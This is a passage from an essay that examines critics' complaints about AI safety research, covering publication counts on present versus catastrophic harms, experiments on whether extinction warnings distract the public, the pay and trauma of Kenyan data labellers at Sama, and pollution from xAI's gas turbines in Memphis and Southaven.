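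Catastrophic harm is also rare in these papers. Only 28 of them, or 1.3%, were mainly about scheming, biological risk, tests for dangerous abilities, or keeping untrustworthy models under control. Three technical subjects made up 72%: interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), and training models to behave as intended. The count of 28 is somewhat low because it leaves out 113 papers on how people could supervise systems that are hard for them to check, and 37 on the theory of artificial agents. Including them would raise the share to about 8%. Lab reports and preprints, which Silva did not collect, contain more work of this kind.

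Even so, the finding doesn't fit well with critics' frequent charge that safety researchers overlook living people because they are preoccupied with extinction. In these papers, most researchers study neither. They study how the model works, how to break it and how to make it follow instructions. Companies want much of this work too, so the finding better fits the complaint that labs define the problem. A more innocent explanation is that automated tests are cheaper and quicker than research with people.

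The researchers' own accounts support that explanation. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Most agreed that research with people produces valuable evidence. They said they lacked the time, money and participants for it, and some reported tensions with their supervisors or institutions. Technical researchers valued such research less than others did and worked across disciplines less often, although several criticised their own field for reducing complicated harms to a single score. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings safety and ethics together, and the people who agreed to interviews were probably already interested in the subject, so resistance in the wider field may well be stronger.

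Abstracts show what researchers choose to put forward, but not what is in the rest of the paper, why they chose the topic, or who will benefit from the result. For example, a method for looking inside a model might later help an auditor discover why a hiring system rejects certain applicants. Many conference authors have no connection with the safety movement, and the funders and campaigners whom critics accuse rarely publish at conferences. The labels are fairly reliable. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of papers about whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and one of the study's authors reviewed the disagreements, though no second person checked those judgements.

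The choice of definition matters more than labelling errors. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller defined safety more broadly than Silva, including robustness, a system's ability to cope with unusual or hostile inputs. Of the papers they classed as safety that also appeared in Silva's collection, Silva's coding put only 27% under safety.

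Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also began with a broad search for AI papers that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They ended the search in November 2023 and selected 383 papers for analysis. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, and only a few papers dealt with existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the ordinary safety engineering of aviation and medicine, and that equating it with existential risk drives away people who would otherwise contribute. Their findings are a good answer to the claim that safety researchers study only extinction. They are a weaker answer to justice advocates, because a paper about noisy data may not address the people who live with a system's mistakes.

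Research by the companies has a similar gap. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues compared papers on generative AI from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with those from six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes uses, such as medicine and finance, and for problems such as misinformation, persuasion and copyright violations. These subjects came up in 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers. Six company papers and 16 university papers dealt with how AI influences behaviour, and none covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

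Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and ideas about existential risk, but their counts cannot separate the two. The small difference between companies and universities suggests that company priorities are only part of the explanation. University researchers also lack access to company data, which would limit their research whatever they believed about extinction.

### Whether safety researchers should fill the gap

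A gap in the research counts against safety researchers only if the missing subjects are their responsibility. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that a system can pass as safe and still do structural harm, meaning harm that follows from its normal operation in an unequal society. For example, an employer's software might reject an applicant for reasons that track race or sex, even though it has no bug and nobody has hacked it. The applicant has to prove discrimination but cannot see how the software reached its decision, and people debating safety have rarely demanded that such decisions be explained. A certificate of safety could then protect the employer.

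Safety researchers publish a lot on interpretability, but mostly for the people who build models. Across Silva's ten conferences, only 31 papers were mainly about explanations for the people a system affects. Deepak P.'s argument is therefore a good reason not to treat safety as sufficient, but a weaker reason to oppose safety rules, since a law can require both tests for catastrophic risk and explanations for rejected applicants.

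Others want safety researchers to take on AI's effects on work. In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) argue that AI may replace workers faster than societies can adapt, with most of the gains going to owners of capital. They cite research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for image creation fell 17% after image generators arrived. They propose support for displaced workers, payment for artists whose work companies use in training, and a wider range of people in policymaking.

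They also connect jobs to loss of control. People have influence over institutions partly because those institutions need their work, so replacing most workers could weaken human control even if no AI system disobeyed. A safety advocate who accepts this argument can't easily treat employment as outside AI safety. But the argument applies much better to mass replacement by future systems than to the pay and conditions of people who work on AI today.

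### Whether warnings reduce concern for other harms

In 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, disputes that demand. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, recruiting 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

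Participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be.

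Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. People also became more inclined to think it could cause immediate harm, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

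One result points towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, narrowly missing statistical significance after the same correction (P = 0.051). The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its margin of error works out at roughly 0.3 points either way, which makes a drop as large as the earlier one unlikely.

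The article's title is firmer than these results. Its text reports no "consistent evidence" of distraction, and Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks did "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following the news for years. More importantly, nobody had to choose between risks when rating them. A person can worry more about everything at once, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has a fixed budget. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, published on LessWrong, goes too far in concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

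*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, interprets the experiments more cautiously, as evidence against distraction in individuals. It leaves open whether distraction affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

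Expert opinion does not seem to have converged on catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by concentration of power and disinformation. Nearer harms such as job loss may concern the public more than extinction does, as Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, based on message tests with 1,063 people.

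### What governments, labs and donors did

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distraction claim into steps that can be checked. One version holds that talk of extinction creates hype and draws investment into AI. To support this, a critic must show that investment rose, that talk of extinction caused the rise, and that the extra investment took something away from work on present harms. The second step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT can explain both the investment and the talk.

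The same steps apply to governments. Public attention to the risk of extinction from AI rose suddenly in the spring of 2023, which makes that year a rough test. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI, since revoked, that dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as the dangers of powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference.

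In Britain, most of the sessions on risk at the government's November summit were about catastrophic dangers. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. None of this looks like a general retreat from addressing present harms. However, lists of bills and orders would not reveal whether governments had announced measures on discrimination and then given them few staff.

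Deepak P. thinks the language of safety changed the European Union's AI Act. In the 2021 draft, "safety" mostly meant the safety of people, listed alongside their health and fundamental rights. In December 2023 the European Parliament announced a deal to ensure that AI itself "is safe". But this compares a draft law with a press release, and the same sentence of the press release also lists respect for fundamental rights and democracy as aims.

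The evidence of a narrow agenda is better at the labs. Their safety frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to Silva, most set no threshold for discrimination, though NVIDIA and Cohere cover it. This shows which harms the labs treat as emergencies, but it would show distraction only if they had cut other work to make room for these. Strauss and colleagues report that attention to bias has waned in company research, but a race to release products could have caused that, rather than warnings about extinction.

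Safety papers at Silva's ten conferences increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213. Ethics kept roughly the same share of all papers, although its share fell at the machine learning and language conferences. Ethics papers focused on race rose from 17 to 69. Safety research has therefore grown mostly alongside ethics research, but these figures don't show whether ethics research would have grown faster without it.

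Grants for work on AI's present harms did not fall either, at least at first. The Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute, DAIR, $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League went from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. That November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how long. Foundations plan their grants months in advance, so later figures would be more informative. The best test would be to track individual donors and government agencies for several years and check whether those that took up catastrophic risk cut their other AI spending relative to those that did not.

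### The argument from division of labour

Many safety advocates answer the charge that they neglect present harms by pointing to the specialists who already study them. Someone who stops working on loss of control to join a more crowded field may do less good. On this view, a narrow agenda is no more a fault in AI safety than in cancer research. This reply depends on whether others do study the neglected harms and have enough money and influence to address them.

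There is a large body of research on discrimination and privacy. Silva's ethics papers include 1,778 mainly about fairness and discrimination and 976 mainly about privacy, but only 58 mainly about labour and data work, 42 about poorer countries or the effects of colonialism, and 33 about environmental and societal impact. Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, had already complained that scholars of AI ethics rarely discussed the labour conditions behind the industry's profits. He thought they preferred abstract ideals such as fairness, partly because the industry helped to fund their field and such ideals did not threaten it.

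If "AI ethics" means the research at these conferences, a safety advocate who says that "AI ethics covers it" is therefore wrong about two of the critics' main subjects. But sociologists, labour economists, environmental scientists and unions also study these subjects, and they mostly publish elsewhere. The advocate's reply needs to be checked separately for each harm.

Some problems may also go unaddressed because safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined 6,442 papers and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Safety researchers may, for example, build a filter without working with the people who know how it affects dialect speakers. The division is less strict than the 83% figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from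 both fields.

Some safety advocates rank extinction risk above present harms rather than proposing a division of labour among equals. Asked on Democracy Now! in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute answered that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". Critics respond by asking who gets the money and the invitations. Specialists in labour or discrimination can do their share only if they have funds and officials listen to them.

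The funding evidence gives the critics mixed support. DAIR's 2023 grant from Ford came to about $550,000 a year, compared with Coefficient Giving's $205 million in under two years. But the ten foundations' pledge was similar in size to Coefficient Giving's total, so one small institute is a poor guide to the whole field. A funding gap also wouldn't prove that one cause took money from the other, because a donor who fears extinction might otherwise have given to malaria prevention or pandemic research.

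The evidence about who gets invited is more awkward for safety advocates. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which summarises the science for governments, lists 19 civil society reviewers, among them the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND. None is a trade union or an association of data workers. The 14 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Reviewers do not decide what the report says, and the list does not show who turned down an invitation. But if safety advocates rely on other specialists to deal with labour and discrimination, they have a reason to ask governments to consult those specialists. Records of whom the advocates nominated would show whether they did.

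## How to judge the complaint about data workers

Data workers are especially relevant to the case against AI safety advocates because companies use their labour to make AI safer. When a chatbot refuses to describe the abuse of a child, it does so partly because people have read and labelled such descriptions. Critics argue that this moves harm from the people who use AI to the people who help build it. Judging the complaint requires knowing what the work involves, what it pays, how it affects the workers and who could change it.

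### Where people enter an AI system

Labelling is the most familiar kind of data work. A worker tags the objects in a photograph, marks a sentence as a threat or describes what happens in a video, and a model learns to do the same from many such examples.

A chatbot's developer first trains a model to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. People then write sample questions with good answers for the model to imitate. Others compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict these choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Safety researchers helped invent this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

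To build a filter, a developer needs labelled examples of whatever it wants to keep out. A detector trained on passages about violence or abuse can remove similar text from the training data and block it in the chatbot's output. Developers also pay people to provoke a model into harmful answers and to grade the results. According to the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project in which workers study their own jobs, people check a system's outputs after release, and their checks become new training data. Some workers stand in for a system when it fails.

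The critics are largely right that everyday safety measures, such as a chatbot's refusals and filters, depend on data work. Their claim is weaker for other parts of the field, because testing whether a model can help build a weapon or has hidden goals requires specialists more than large teams of labellers.

### Sama and the filter for ChatGPT

The best-documented case appears in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, a TIME report by Perrigo (2023). GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was prone to producing violent, sexist and racist text. To build a detector for such text, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of passages in November 2021 to Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company with a large office in Nairobi. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail. Sama called itself an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped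 more than 50,000 people out of poverty.

Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the workers. About three dozen people in three teams labelled sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI had signed three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour.

The most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of about $170 a month. They received about $70 more because the material was explicit, and could earn commission for speed and accuracy. After tax this came to at least $1.32 an hour, or $1.44 for someone who exceeded every target. The senior workers who checked the labels could reach $2. Sama disputed these figures, but its own did not change the picture much:

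| | Workers and documents | Sama's spokesperson |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Share of the $12.50 rate | 11% to 16% | 12% to 30% |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2 to 4 minutes | about 8 minutes |

Sama would not tell Perrigo which jobs paid close to $3.74. It pointed out that the $12.50 also covered offices, benefits and team leaders, so the difference was not all profit. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. The lowest figure Sama gave was below that, but it was after tax, and minimum wages are normally stated before tax, which narrows the gap.

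At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work. At the wages Perrigo reported, the workers would have taken home between $21,000 and $32,000 for those hours. Doubling their take-home pay would therefore have cost OpenAI roughly another $21,000 to $32,000, plus tax. When the article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $29 billion.

All four workers said the job had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading about a man having sex with a dog in front of a child. "That was torture," he told Perrigo, and said that after a week of such passages "you are disturbed from thinking through that picture." The workers could see counsellors, but all four said the sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of pressure to be productive. One said managers repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama replied that licensed therapists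 were available at any time, individually or in groups.

Sama's work for OpenAI ended early. In February 2022 Sama began collecting sexual and violent images for a separate OpenAI project and delivered a sample of 1,400, for which OpenAI paid $787.50. A billing document listed some of the images under OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images, blamed a miscommunication and said it had not opened them. Sama said it cancelled all its work for OpenAI after its East African staff raised concerns. Managers gave workers a different reason, TIME's investigation of Sama's work for Facebook, published on 14 February. Both reasons may be true. Three days after the investigation appeared, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work.

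Managers told the labellers that Sama no longer wanted to expose them to such material. "We replied that for us, it was a way to provide for our families," one said. Most moved to lower-paid work without the monthly bonus, and some lost their jobs.

### From the first lawsuits to Sama's liquidation

Sama also employed content moderators, who decide whether posts should be taken down. *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) describes one of them, a former science teacher it calls Wabe. Within weeks of starting to moderate Facebook posts, he was seeing his friends' faces in the shadows. TIME's investigation of this work led to a lawsuit against Facebook in Kenya and a successful vote to form a union, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content, cutting about 200 jobs in Nairobi,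 and concentrate on labelling images and video.

Sama's staff still had to view disturbing material. In February 2026 workers told Swedish newspapers that they had to watch footage from Meta's smart glasses in which people used the toilet and had sex. Less than two months later, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026), Meta had ended the contract, and on 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. The timing suggests that the workers lost their jobs for speaking out, but it does not prove it. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

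By then, HapaKenya (2026) reported, petitioners in the Kenyan cases were seeking more than $1.6 billion, and Kenya's data protection regulator was investigating the glasses. Thirty former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. One of the moderators accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating workers and dismissing those who disobeyed.

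On 9 November 2026, TIME reported that Sama had told its creditors by letter that it was closing down and selling its assets (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). A week later, Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reported that The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wanted compensation for data workers and tighter rules for outsourcing. The group argued that workers are left to seek redress from a contractor and cannot get it from the company that benefits.

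Three times, a contract ended after publicity about Sama's work, and each time workers lost income. An outsider who exposes such conditions should ask the client to improve the terms and pay for care and redundancy, since a client can respond to criticism of a contract by ending it.

### What workers say and ask for

Researchers and reporters usually choose which workers to quote. Two research institutes, Gebru's DAIR and the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, set up the Data Workers' Inquiry to give workers more control. Workers spend two to four months investigating their own workplaces, and the project pays them for all their hours. Kauffman, Salim Wagner and colleagues explain in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research* that the workers help design, interpret and frame the research. The project's reports, films and zines document psychological,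 physical and sexual abuse, as well as attempts to form unions. They are good evidence of what can happen in the industry, but not of how often it happens, because people with a grievance have more reason to take part.

Michael Geoffrey Asia, who wrote one of these accounts, describes in 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* spending eight hours a day labelling pornography, then starting a second job posing as AI sex chatbots for customers who were probably in the United States. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress, and said, "My body is like, not functioning at all."

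Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association. The association gained 339 members in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, and had about 1,100 by June 2026. It wants better pay and benefits, proper mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. Its president, Joan Kinyua, is a former data labeler. She and her colleagues say that companies do make some concessions, and that the outsourcing firm CloudFactory, for example, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

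The association and WageIndicator, a foundation that collects data on pay, surveyed 57 Kenyan data workers in 2026. Most had a university degree, and their average age was about 27. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) reports that 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, after adjusting for hours. Only about two in ten men and none of the women earned a "living tariff", the amount a self-employed person needs to cover living costs as well as internet, power and insurance. The women did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. Six in ten respondents found their work mentally exhausting.

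The survey was small and voluntary, and Sama was laying people off at the time, which probably partly explains why nine in ten respondents worried about their future. The layoffs don't explain the pay figures as easily. Edwin Mwaura, who has labelled data for eight years and has worked on prompts for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, said some colleagues sit in a chair for 16 or 18 hours a day because each task pays so little. Ephantus Kanyugi, the association's vice president, had just seen a platform offer $0.30 for 1,000 tasks, which is about 11 cents an hour if each task takes ten seconds.

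Workers have also started to apply the word "safety" to their own conditions. On 15 and 16 April 2026 the Global Center on AI Governance and the consultancy Careful Industries held a workshop in Nairobi with the Data Labelers Association and other groups. Sama announced its 1,108 redundancies on the second day. The groups at the workshop treated AI safety as something people experience in their bodies, and asked whether a system is safely made as well as safe to deploy and use. A car, similarly, is not a safe product in every sense if the factory injures the people who build it.

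### Expert raters and feedback from AI

Once models could write passable essays, labs also needed people who could judge a proof, a diagnosis or a large program. Recruitment firms such as Mercor and Surge AI find doctors, lawyers and engineers for this work, many of whom earn tens of dollars an hour or more. A lab can therefore truthfully report that its average rater earns a good wage even if people elsewhere in its supply chain do not, so the lowest wage is more informative than the average.

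AI can also do some of the rating. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, in which a model ranks answers according to a written list of principles. People no longer had to judge which of two answers was less harmful, although they still judged which was more helpful. This answers part of the complaint by sparing some workers from reading the worst material. It also removes work that some of them depend on, as the Sama labellers told their managers. A lab that automates the job still has to decide what it owes the people who did it.

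### A checklist for a lab's supply chain

The Kenyan cases suggest seven things to ask a lab about.

| Question | A good answer | Why to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Who employs the workers? | The lab names every supplier and subcontractor, and reports who is self-employed. | In 2023 OpenAI did not disclose its suppliers. |
| Does pay meet a local living wage? | The lowest take-home pay does, after counting unpaid waiting, training and searching for tasks. | Most workers in the 2026 survey earned the minimum wage, but few earned a living tariff. |
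| How much disturbing material may one person see? | The contract sets a daily limit, and workers can change tasks without losing pay. | At Sama, leaving explicit material meant losing a bonus worth over 40% of basic salary. |
| What care do workers get? | They see a private counsellor in paid time, with no effect on their targets, and can continue after the job ends. | Workers said that pressure to produce kept them from counselling. |
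| What must they keep secret? | Agreements protect users' data but let workers discuss pay, health and dangers with doctors, unions and regulators. | Perrigo's sources feared for their livelihoods if he named them. |
| Can they organise? | The contractor recognises a union, and the lab promises not to move the work because of one. | Former moderators allege intimidation. |
| Who audits? | Auditors independent of the lab and contractor interview workers in private and publish the results. | Sama advertised its own ethics. |

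The first question matters most in practice, because nobody can check the other answers if the lab keeps the company's name secret. Contracts, payslips and shift records are better evidence than a lab's code of conduct or a few interviews. Workers have already written some of the terms a lab could adopt. *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up* (Kinyua, 2025) credits Kinyua with a leading part in Kenya's first model contract and voluntary code of conduct for AI data workers. Since the code is voluntary, a lab would have to write it into its contracts to make it binding.

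Safety organisations should ask themselves the same questions, because many studies of model behaviour use paid raters or testers, and in those studies the researchers are the client.

### How good the replies are

One defence of the industry is that data work is better than the local alternatives. Some workers' statements support this. The labellers who lost the OpenAI project had wanted to keep it, and Kinyua says of her own low-paid work that "at least I was earning something." This is a strong argument against boycotts and against a lab leaving a country to avoid criticism, but a weak defence of the terms of the work. A person may prefer a bad job to no job and still have a fair claim to counselling or a limit on graphic material, especially when the client could easily pay for these. Kinyua also says that younger workers accept low pay because they don't know how much they should earn,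 which makes their consent weaker evidence that the terms are fair.

Labs often reply that contractors are responsible. OpenAI told Perrigo that it set no productivity targets and that Sama managed pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could opt out without penalty and that Sama limited their exposure. Contractors do make choices of their own, as Sama did when it stopped collecting images. But the client chooses the material, agrees the price, and can end the work or choose another supplier. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI phased out its work with the labelling company Scale AI days after Meta invested billions in Scale, although OpenAI said it had already begun to do so. If a lab can drop a supplier for commercial reasons, it can also make decent conditions a term of the contract. Sama's liquidation adds a practical reason to hold clients responsible, because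 workers may win a case against a company that has no money left.

A third reply, that labour law is the right remedy, has much to support it. A law binds every employer, including those that don't care about their reputation, and Kenyan courts have been moving in the workers' favour. In July 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled that employers cannot use repeated short contracts to deny people the rights of permanent staff (Kamau, 2026, *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*). Another ruling lets outsourced workers join unions and benefit from collective agreements (Omelo and Nyarianya, *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*). The High Court also held that it could hear claims against Meta over hate speech in Ethiopia because Facebook's posts were reviewed in Nairobi (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*).

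Labour law is slow, however. Claims that followed TIME's 2022 investigation were still pending when Sama began to close. The law also protects employees better than self-employed people who find tasks on platforms, and governments may hesitate to enforce it. Gathimba argues that Kenya's government, eager for outsourcing jobs, has in effect sided with Meta. Labour law can still be the right remedy, but a lab cannot use the courts as a reason to do nothing while cases are pending. Outsiders can help by paying for lawyers, which some people also favour as a way to slow AI down.

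Safety advocates reply, correctly, that fair pay would not make a dangerous model safe. A lab could pass every item on the checklist and still lose control of a system, and a researcher who studies that risk has no special duty to become a labour organiser. But few critics claim that fair pay would make a model safe. They say that the people who make AI safer should not be harmed by doing so, and an advocate can agree without changing any view about extinction.

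Working conditions may affect safety in the narrower sense too. In March 2022 a Sama worker was unsure whether to label a story as sexual violence, because it began with a rape but one character later seemed to consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers, but the document Perrigo saw contains no reply. Someone with two to four minutes for each passage will get cases like this wrong more often than someone with time to think and a person to ask, and the filter will learn the mistakes. Nobody has measured how much this affects the finished product. A lab could do so by giving the same passages to rushed and unrushed teams and comparing the resulting filters.

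The two groups' interests overlap most clearly on confidentiality agreements. Safety advocates want lab staff to be free to warn the public, and Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign away that freedom when he left OpenAI. Data workers see what models produce and what companies collect, and in the case of Meta's glasses they told the press. The reason for defending a San Francisco engineer's right to speak also applies to a labeller in Nairobi.

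## How to judge the complaint about data centres and the people who live near them

AI companies train and run their models in data centres, buildings full of computers. Critics say these buildings waste energy, drain water supplies, pollute the air and raise electricity bills, and that AI safety advocates say little about this. Some complaints concern one person's use of a chatbot, others the whole industry or a single neighbourhood, and an effect that is trivial at one scale can be serious at another.

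### One prompt, one industry, one town

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly as much as 80,000 American homes. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, used about the same ratio in a case against Elon Musk's company xAI. Its *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) equates 495 megawatts with 400,000 homes, or about 10,800 kilowatt-hours per home each year.

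Someone who sends a chatbot 100 short text prompts a day, at 0.3 watt-hours each, uses about 11 kilowatt-hours a year, a tenth of one per cent of their home's electricity. The 0.3 figure is close to what the companies reported in 2025. Google gave 0.24 watt-hours for its median text prompt, and Sam Altman gave 0.34 for an average ChatGPT query.

Both calculations can be right because a data centre serves so many people. If the 100-megawatt site did nothing but answer short prompts, it could answer 100 a day for each of 80 million users. Each user would add very little to the site's effect on its neighbours, but the neighbours would live with the combined effect.

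Short prompts are a poor guide to the electricity used by AI agents, which may work on a task for hours and call a model repeatedly. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for xAI's Colossus 2 data centre that allow a rough estimate. In July 2026 the data centre had about 770,000 AI chips and needed nearly a gigawatt to run them, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, an agent that kept one chip fully busy for an hour would use as much electricity as 4,300 short prompts. If it ran eight hours a day for 250 working days, it would use a quarter of a home's annual electricity. The real figure could be much lower, because a chip usually serves many requests at once, or higher, because the largest models run on several chips together. The reassuring arithmetic therefore holds for someone who asks a chatbot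 questions, but it may not hold for someone who runs a team of agents all day.

US data centres used about 4.7% of the country's electricity in 2024 and could use between 9.5% and 15.3% by 2030, according to estimates cited in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). These figures include ordinary computing, though AI drives most of the growth. Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, so some developers build their own power plants. In the first half of 2026, the planned capacity of gas plants that would directly power US data centres nearly doubled, to 189 gigawatts.

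Google estimated that its median text prompt uses 0.26 millilitres of water, so half a litre would cover about 1,900 prompts. This counts the water that cools Google's data centres but not the water that power plants use. It also doesn't measure the effect on a dry town with a large data centre, where residents need to know how much of the local supply the site takes on the hottest days. To judge the effect on electricity bills, they need to know who pays for new power lines and plants, and who would keep paying if the data centre closed early.

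### xAI's first site in Memphis

In June 2024 the chamber of commerce in Memphis, Tennessee, unexpectedly announced that xAI would build a supercomputer there, Fortune reported. The data centre, Colossus 1, stands beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighbourhood. Within months, residents and local groups discovered that xAI was powering it with 35 gas turbines without air permits. None of the turbines had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require, according to *‘How come I can’t breathe?’* (Wittenberg 2025). South Memphis already led the state in emergency visits for asthma. Shelby County later gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines on the condition that they use selective catalytic reduction, which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from exhaust. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles.

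The evidence that Colossus 1 made the air much worse is mixed. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Batbaatar and colleagues modelled xAI's reported emissions and calculated that fine particles in nearby neighbourhoods would rise by about 1%, from a level already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in particles, and two days of measurements in June 2025 agreed with the model. A critic of the city's own two-day test told MLK50 (2025), a Memphis news outlet, that nobody would find high pollution with the wind blowing the other way.

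Researchers at the University of Tennessee looked at nitrogen dioxide instead, at TIME's request. They found that average levels had risen by 3%, but peak levels had risen by 79% around the data centre and 9% in Boxtown. Both can be true because short bursts of pollution barely change an average. The results support a complaint about spikes near the site better than a claim that the turbines transformed the air of southwest Memphis.

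### The power plant in Southaven

xAI did something similar on a much larger scale for Colossus 2, its second Memphis data centre. In July 2025 a subsidiary, MZX Tech, bought land about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. On 25 July xAI told Mississippi's environmental regulator that it planned to install gas turbines there. Four days later the regulator replied, in a letter of two paragraphs, that the turbines needed no permit. It considered them "mobile", because each would sit on a trailer, and "temporary", because each would stay for less than 12 months. One of the models is almost 100 feet long and weighs more than 200,000 pounds once installed.

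xAI had 18 turbines on the site by the end of August 2025, 27 by December and 69 a year after it began. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote that it had always regulated such turbines as stationary sources, even portable ones. Thermal drone footage, which Simon (2026), in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*, published in February, showed that xAI was still running them.

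In March Mississippi gave xAI a permit for a different plant on the same land, with catalytic controls on all 41 permanent turbines. The state had held a public hearing on that plant in February, when the temporary turbines had already been running for months. xAI is behind schedule on the permanent plant and expects to finish it in early 2027, according to court documents cited by DeSoto County News. Until then it relies on the temporary fleet. In late July only 14 of the 69 turbines had catalytic controls.

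### What the turbines emit, and who breathes it

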